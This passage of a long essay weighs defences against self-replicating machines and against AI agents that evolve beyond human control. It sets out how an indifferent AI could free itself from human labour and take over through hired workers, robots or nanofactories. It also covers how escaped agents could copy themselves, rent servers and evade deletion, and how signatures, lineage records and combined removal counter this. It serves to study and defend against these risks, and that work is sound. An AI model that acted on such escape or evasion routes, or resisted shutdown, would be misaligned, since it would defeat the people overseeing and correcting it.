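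In his letters to Smalley, Drexler had described the alternative, a desktop nanofactory in which small machines, fixed in place along conveyors, would assemble small parts into larger ones. It could make the parts for a second nanofactory but, like a car plant, could not move around or consume a forest. In a later edition of his book, Drexler complained that a misreading of the original had made molecular manufacturing a taboo subject in the United States for a decade.

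*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a 2004 book by Freitas and Merkle, says an acceptable design should be incapable of "natural evolution". One way is to broadcast instructions to the machines from outside. The machines then carry no description of themselves, so a damaged machine cannot pass on an altered description, and selection cannot improve them.

These designs protect well against accidents but poorly against an AI that runs the factory, because whoever sends the instructions decides what the machines build. An indifferent AI in that position would have no use for grey goo, which would be hard to direct and might consume its equipment. It would have more use for ordinary factories it could control, and the harm to people would come from the resources those factories consumed. Freitas's figures suggest that living things would be an odd first choice as a source of carbon, since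 the world's coal contains at least nine times as much.

### Engineered organisms as the nearer danger

Living cells already copy themselves from common materials, outdoors and without a factory, as assemblers were supposed to do. Somebody who wanted a dangerous replicator would therefore find it much easier to alter an organism than to invent a machine. Joy's greatest fear about genetic engineering was that someone would deliberately create a plague. Freitas mentions "green goo", the biological counterpart of grey goo.

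This field is also moving faster. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that AI models had designed complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of the viruses worked. The viruses are harmless to people and have very small genomes, but nothing comparable exists for machines made of diamond.

The closest thing to grey goo in current biology is mirror life, organisms whose molecules are mirror images of the usual ones. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might escape the immune defences and natural enemies that keep ordinary bacteria in check, and could cause mass deaths among people, animals and plants. They thought the ability to make such bacteria was at least a decade away, and recommended that nobody try without strong evidence that it would be safe. Mirror bacteria would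 use a mirror-image version of existing biochemistry, whereas Drexler's assemblers would need a new kind of chemistry.

Engineered organisms, though, would do little to make an indifferent AI independent of people. A plague could kill people, but it would not replace a failed transformer or make a computer chip. An AI that still relied on human labour would lose its electricity soon after its victims stopped going to work. An AI with any foresight would avoid this, but a careless one might not, and a person who ordered an obedient AI to help with a plague might not care. Engineered organisms are therefore the nearer danger to people.

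### Whether the argument needs nanotechnology

Finney's fourth assumption was that the AI succeeds in wiping out humanity. For an indifferent AI, this depends on its ability to act in the physical world. An AI with money can do that without exotic technology. It can hire people over the internet to rent buildings, install machines and sign for deliveries, and they need not know who is paying them. It could do a great deal of harm this way, but it would depend on its workers as any employer does, and they can refuse, go on strike or call the police.

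Robots could remove that dependence. In a passage Joy quotes, Moravec expected robotic industries to compete with one another for matter, energy and space, driving up prices until people could not afford to live and died out. The robots in this account do not attack people or use nanotechnology. Moravec added that governments could prevent extinction for a long time by taxing the robots' output to support people, so his argument depends on people losing political control as well as their jobs.

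Drexler also argued that rulers have always needed subjects to grow food, make goods and fight, which has given even cruel rulers a reason to keep most people alive. With assemblers and advanced AI, a state could prosper while discarding anyone, or in principle everyone. So could an AI in charge of the state's machines. This argument depends on human work becoming unnecessary, which large robots could bring about as well as small ones.

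| Physical means | Situation at the end of 2026 | Whether it would free an AI from human labour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hired people | Available now | No |
| Engineered organisms | Researchers alter them routinely and have designed simple viruses | No, because they cannot maintain machines |
| Robots | In use, but people build, supply and repair them | Only if robots did all the work, from mines to chip factories |
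| Nanofactories | Nobody has built one | Largely, if the AI also controlled their energy and raw materials |
| Free-living nanomachines | Nobody has built one, and some critics think they could not outdo bacteria | In principle, if they could also build and repair computers |

An indifferent AI could therefore still be dangerous without nanotechnology, but the danger would develop more slowly and be easier to see. In Yudkowsky's story, the AI gets everything it needs from a few deliveries, and nobody notices until too late. An economy that robots can run by themselves would take many years to build and would need permits, investors and power lines. People would have to cooperate at almost every stage, and they might well do so because each stage would be profitable. Someone who finds assemblers implausible has good reason to doubt a sudden catastrophe, but much less reason to dismiss a gradual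 one in which people hand over mines, power stations and factories to AI because it runs them more cheaply.

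## Whether the risk justifies defensive research

Nobody has yet found software evolving in the wild without human help, let alone an indifferent AI that evolved that way. Money spent on defences now might therefore guard against something that never happens. But if such software appeared and its population doubled every day, people would have little time to invent a defence. Whether the research is justified also depends on the type of defence, since some cost very little and others could be dangerous themselves.

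### Kinds of defensive research

Some defensive research would try to detect evolving populations of programs. Security companies already sort malware into families, usually on the assumption that a programmer wrote each new version. A researcher looking for evolution would check whether variants arise as the programs copy themselves, and whether some of them are becoming more common. Tests of whether an AI model can copy itself already provide one form of monitoring.

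Other researchers would work on containment, so that people can experiment with evolving programs safely, or on active defences that find and delete escaped replicators. Researchers could also study how selection changes goals by taking a model trained to avoid harming people, letting copies of it compete for a thousand generations under different rules, and measuring how quickly the training wears off. This would help because arguments about evolved goals still rest mostly on mathematical models with invented numbers.

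These aims can conflict. An experiment on goals requires the kind of evolving AI that researchers need to contain, and a program that can hunt replicators across other people's computers shares many of the replicators' abilities.

### Shields, bans and built-in limits

The oldest proposals were for nanotechnology. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler suggested "active shields", tiny automated machines that would destroy dangerous replicators as white blood cells destroy bacteria. He also suggested that researchers experiment inside a sealed laboratory so small that escape would be almost impossible. *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, explains that a wall one centimetre thick around a device a thousandth of a millimetre across is like a wall kilometres thick around a person. Software has no equivalent wall, because the sandbox that confines a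 program is itself software.

Bill Joy thought the shield would be extremely dangerous because nothing could stop it from attacking the living world it was supposed to protect. He proposed relinquishment instead, which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the search for some kinds of knowledge. The novelist John Robert Marlow, writing in Nanotechnology Now (2004), called active shields "seemingly suicidal", though he admitted that his own proposal was also insane in its way.

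Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, opposed relinquishment because he thought a ban would fail and would mainly hold back the responsible groups who might have built defences. In 2000 he had proposed a moratorium on artificial life in the form of free-living machines, but exempted software simulations, which he considered essential preparation.

According to *On the need for self-replicating nanotech assemblers*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil believed that people would still need self-copying machines to defend themselves against malicious ones, because a factory with a fixed output cannot keep up with an enemy that doubles. This is less of a problem for software, because a company can send an update to a billion computers from its own servers. The defence does not have to copy itself, so nobody has to worry about it evolving.

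The Foresight Institute published guidelines in June 2000, after a 1999 workshop in Monterey. Their central rule was that artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". The guidelines also discouraged mutation outside sealed laboratories and asked that replicating systems leave audit trails. Designers could make a machine depend on an artificial "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, or set a date for it to stop working.

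The most ingenious Foresight rule was that a replicator carrying its own blueprint should encrypt it so that any copying error turns the whole blueprint into nonsense. Nearly every mutant would then fail to function, leaving selection almost nothing to act on. Ray had done the opposite in Tierra, where he chose the instructions so that flipping any bit produced another valid one.

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reports that the physicist Freeman Dyson found the guidelines "a bit too cautious" but pointed out that people could relax them later. Biologists had relaxed their own rules for combining DNA from different organisms, which privately funded laboratories followed voluntarily.

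In *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, Jacobstein (2006) did not endorse a treaty, warning that a ban that was 99.99% effective would leave the technology to the 0.01% who ignored it. He therefore wanted research on countermeasures alongside the rules, including an "immune system" that could respond to hostile replicators. He conceded that skilled attackers might turn such a system against itself, and that attack and defence might keep adapting to each other, as predators and prey do. The Foresight Institute's later *Defend Against Physical Threats* discusses "multipolar" shields, which would spread control among several parties.

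In 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a nanotechnology bill that would have required a review of self-replicating machines, defensive technologies and the use of nanotechnology to develop AI. The final law required only a study of whether molecular self-assembly was feasible.

### The proposals of 2026

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry would change the conditions for natural selection directly. Their abstract, which The Living Library reproduces, proposes to "gate replication, treat model variants as genetic material, and reshape selection pressures". The Brighter Side of News gives more detail. An AI would need a person's approval before it deployed or hosted itself. Reviewers would check adapters and merged models and record where they came from, so that if a merged model had a hidden fault, its developers could find every other model with the same ancestor. Routine tests would put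 deceptive variants at a disadvantage, so that they left fewer copies. Harris's advice to select on automated measures of performance has a similar purpose. The paper also supports licences, staged releases, audits and ways for people to override an AI.

The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says that human control over AI reproduction must be centralised and "absolute and complete". That is no longer possible for models whose weights are already public, but it is more realistic for the most capable new models. Jacobstein observed that controls on nuclear weapons had partly worked because their raw materials were scarce, whereas nanotechnology could use carbon, which is everywhere. Training a leading AI model also depends on a scarce resource, because it takes enormous numbers of chips that few companies have, but copying a finished model takes only widely available resources.

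Rana and Singh want regulators to know when such controls are necessary. They propose adding an "evolvability risk assessment" to the checks that developers already make. It would examine the whole system around a model for five properties, which together make up an evolutionary loop. An invented customer service agent shows how one small change can complete the loop:

| Property | Agent that answers customers | Same agent with an account for renting servers |
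| --- | --- | --- |
| Starts new copies of itself | No | Yes |
| Has prompts, memories or code that copies can inherit | It keeps notes, but no copy inherits them | Yes |
| Changes that material | Yes, it edits its notes | Yes |
| Faces selection | The company deletes notes that lead to poor ratings | Copies that can pay for their servers also last longer |
| Can act on the outside world | Only by talking to customers | Yes, through the internet |

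The underlying model is the same in both columns, so a test of the model alone would miss the difference. Evaluators would also have to repeat the assessment whenever somebody gave the agent a new tool. Rana and Singh see a reason to start soon in Continual Harness, a 2026 system in which an agent rewrites its own prompt, skills and memory during a single unbroken run.

They would require developers of powerful agents to keep lineage records covering prompts, memories, tools, adapters, merges, reward models and settings. An agent could be released only if it could not acquire cloud computers or deploy itself without supervision, ran in a sandbox, and had its riskiest actions logged by a separate system. Each variant would also need a digital signature that its developer could revoke. This resembles the Foresight rule on encrypted blueprints, because a computer that checks signatures will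 not run an altered copy. Before release, the developer would also have to test whether the agent still accepts being shut down in conditions unlike those of its training.

These rules are sensible, but most are prohibitions rather than the measurable thresholds that Rana and Singh ask for. Regulators could, for example, measure the average number of working copies that each copy makes before somebody removes it. That number has to stay below one. Developers could estimate it on a test network with realistic defences, although the result would hold only for networks about as well defended.

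Boudry also supports preventive bans and expects obedient AI to hunt down the agents that escape despite them. Whether this works depends on how thorough the hunt is.

### Why imperfect removal breeds resistance

Suppose administrators find a million copies of an evolving program and delete all but ten. The ten survived because they had inherited a better way of hiding, and each copy becomes two every day. The time until there are a million again is:

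10 × 2ᵗ = 1,000,000

t = log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 days

The population returns to its old size in about 17 days, and every copy can hide, so repeating the sweep would achieve almost nothing. This is why Müller and colleagues compare imperfect control to antibiotics.

The argument depends on heredity. If the ten had survived only because their computers happened to be off that day, their descendants would be no better at hiding, and a second sweep would work as well as the first. It also depends on how many copies there are when the sweep begins. If one copy in 100,000 is resistant, the odds of removing them all are:

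| Copies at the time of the sweep | Resistant copies expected | Chance of removing every copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.005% |

Imperfect control can therefore still succeed against a small population. At one doubling a day, a thousand copies become about a million in ten days, and a ten-day delay makes control almost certain to fail when it would otherwise have been almost certain to succeed. This is a strong reason for early detection.

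Defenders also have reason to use different methods together. Suppose the programs are agents made of text files, and defenders can either delete the files or block the accounts through which the agents use a language model. One copy in 100,000 can withstand each method, and withstanding one doesn't make a copy more likely to withstand the other. If defenders use both at once, only one copy in ten billion survives, so a population of a million almost certainly disappears. If they only delete files at first, ten copies survive and multiply to a million in 17 days. If they then block accounts, ten copies survive again, and after another 17 days there are a million copies that can withstand both methods. Doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once for the same reason. The advantage shrinks if a single change, such as moving to a new kind of device, defeats both methods.

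Prevention is even better, because selection cannot act on a program that cannot copy itself. Requiring approval before copying and signatures on variants both help. Continual but only partly effective policing is the worst choice, because it leaves the population large and favours the copies that evade it. Boudry observes that humanity has eradicated only one infectious disease that affects people, smallpox, and expects a stalemate that people can live with. To maintain that stalemate, defenders need only keep the population small, but they must keep finding new methods for as long as it survives.

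### The argument from precaution

Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle to justify acting before the danger is certain. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Müller and colleagues go further, saying that because some experts think society could collapse, "the only acceptable action" is to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. They add that AI companies are secretive and that progress can speed itself up, so nobody should be confident about the timing. They also find it alarming that their intuition agrees with Hendrycks's. That agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they had read his paper and built on it.

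Boudry objects that the principle counts the harm a technology might do but not the harm of going without it. He argues that opposition to nuclear power led to tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil fuel air pollution. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several countries stopped using the AstraZeneca vaccine because of rare blood clots, even though the disease caused far more clots than the vaccine. He allows that a narrower "anti-catastrophe principle", which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has defended, may apply when a risk is terrible and irreversible.

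The Rio wording holds up better against this criticism than the rule of planning for the worst, because it covers only cost-effective measures and so still requires someone to compare costs with benefits. A rule based only on the worst outcome gives no guidance when every option has a terrible one. For instance, banning all AI agents might prevent an evolutionary disaster, but it might also prevent the work that would have stopped a pandemic.

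Boudry's examples weigh most heavily against sweeping bans, which sacrifice a technology's benefits, and only slightly against detection research, which mainly costs money. He endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild. Under that ban, people could still get most of the benefits from agents that stay where their owners put them.

### The argument from expected value

An expected-value calculation multiplies the size of a loss by its probability. The steps leading to the loss come from Finney's list in the Extropian debate, with his third assumption in its weaker form. The probabilities below are invented. Each assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and together they cover the next fifty years.

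| Step | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Evolution outside human control produces a capable AI | 10% |
| The AI meets no bottleneck as it improves | 30% |
| It is indifferent to people and takes what they need | 50% |
| It has enough physical reach to kill everyone | 2% |
| This is a bad thing | 100% |

The chance of catastrophe is:

0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.02 × 1 = 0.0003

That is three in ten thousand, or an expected loss of about 2.5 million lives in a world of 8.3 billion people. A $1 billion research programme that prevented one in a hundred of these catastrophes would save about 25,000 lives on average, at $40,000 each. US agencies approve safety rules that cost more than $13 million per life saved, so by that standard the programme is well worth funding. But the most efficient health charities save a life for roughly $5,000, so a donor who wants to save as many lives as possible should fund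 them first.

The fourth step is the least certain. It depends on whether robots can run an economy without people, whether anyone can build molecular machines, and how much control people hand over. Reasonable guesses could differ by a factor of thousands:

| Chance of the fourth step | Chance of catastrophe | Cost per life saved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 3 in 1,000 | $4,000 |
| 2% | 3 in 10,000 | $40,000 |
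| 0.02% | 3 in a million | $4 million |
| 0.002% | 3 in 10 million | $40 million |

The programme is worthwhile by the government's standard if the chance of the fourth step is more than about 0.006%, or one in 16,000, and by the charity standard if it is above 16%. Current evidence cannot settle whether the chance is above 16%, but it would take considerable confidence to put it below 0.006%.

Averaging the estimates is of limited help because the highest one largely determines the result. Giving equal weight to 20% and 0.002%, for example, produces an average of about 10%. Critics have reason to be suspicious of such calculations, since anyone can dominate the answer by proposing a high enough estimate and asking for it to be given half the weight. The assumption that research would prevent one catastrophe in a hundred is just as uncertain, and if research increased the risk, the benefit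 would become a loss.

Still, the calculation favors modest measures over drastic ones. A billion dollars is little to pay for even a slight reduction in a risk this large. The policing by force that Leitl called for would have killed people immediately, in return for an uncertain reduction in a danger decades away.

### Objections

The table shows that low probability alone does not settle whether defensive research is justified, though some people think the danger is too unlikely or too distant. *Robot Evolution*, a 2021 article on the ethics of evolving robots, says that robots with only animal-level intelligence could do serious harm if they were numerous and cooperated. That makes some harm more likely, but a swarm of dangerous robots would be a much smaller disaster than the one in the calculation.

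The stronger half of the objection is that the risk is distant, because early research can aim at the wrong target. Someone designing a defence against evolving software in 2000 would have planned for worms, and would hardly have thought of agents whose heredity consists of a few text files. The Foresight guidelines were meant to regulate assemblers, which still do not exist. Early work is therefore most useful when it applies to existing systems or studies questions that will matter whatever form the replicators take, such as how quickly resistance evolves.

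Ordinary computer security may also be enough to contain evolving AI. A reply in the comments on one of Boudry's essays describes viruses and worms as a decades-long natural experiment, in which self-copying software has had billions of machines to attack and has never come close to bringing down civilisation. Fixing security flaws and checking who can use a computer would hinder evolving AI as much as any other intruder.

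But in those decades, defenders mostly faced programs that did not evolve. Rana and Singh regard cybersecurity as necessary but point out that it does not reveal when a set of AI systems has become a population under selection. It also encourages a measure of success that does not suit evolving programs. Cleaning 99.999% of infected machines is an excellent result against an ordinary worm, but if the worm can evolve, the cleanup may select for survivors that are harder to remove. The security industry could probably address these gaps by adding lineage tracking and combined removal to its existing work, which would cost far less than building a separate system.

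Experiments could also create the kind of AI they are supposed to guard against. In 2000 Molloy answered Finney's list by proposing real experiments on how wild AI might evolve. Such experiments would face the danger The NESS raised, that a sandboxed AI might only seem safe. Boudry compares dangerous AI research with virology, where scientists have argued for years over experiments that make viruses more infectious.

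The invented probabilities give a rough limit on how much danger such research may add. The programme removes 1% of a risk of three in ten thousand, which is three in a million. If a capable AI did evolve after escaping from an experiment, the probability of catastrophe would be 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.02, or three in a thousand. The programme therefore does more harm than good if its chance of producing such an AI exceeds about one in a thousand. That is a demanding standard for experiments with capable agents, given the break-in at Hugging Face.

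Researchers can study many questions without capable agents. They can test how hunting selects for hiding, or how fast an unused trait decays, with programs that run only on a simulated machine, as Tierra's did. The results may not carry over fully to language models, but an escape would be harmless. Selecting capable models for their ability to evade removal is much harder to justify, because a successful experiment would produce the program that defenders fear, and publishing the method would let others produce it too.

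The last objection is that other dangers from AI should get the money first. A criminal can already misuse an obedient model, and a single badly trained AI could do great damage without any evolution. These dangers require fewer steps than Finney lists. But much of the useful defensive research would also help against them. Tests for deception and limits on which computers an agent may rent would be worth having even if no AI evolved outside human control. Lineage records would also help a developer trace an ordinary fault.

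Research that applies only to evolving AI should therefore start small. A few groups could measure resistance in simulated populations and work out how to recognise evolution in samples of real malware. Active defences that move through other people's computers should wait until there is a threat for them to counter, because they carry risks of their own as soon as someone releases them. Shields against nanomachines are a lower priority, since nobody can test them while nobody knows how to build the machines. When Open Philanthropy reviewed atomically precise manufacturing as a possible cause to fund, it was unsure whether policy research would achieve much while experts still disagreed about whether the technology was feasible.
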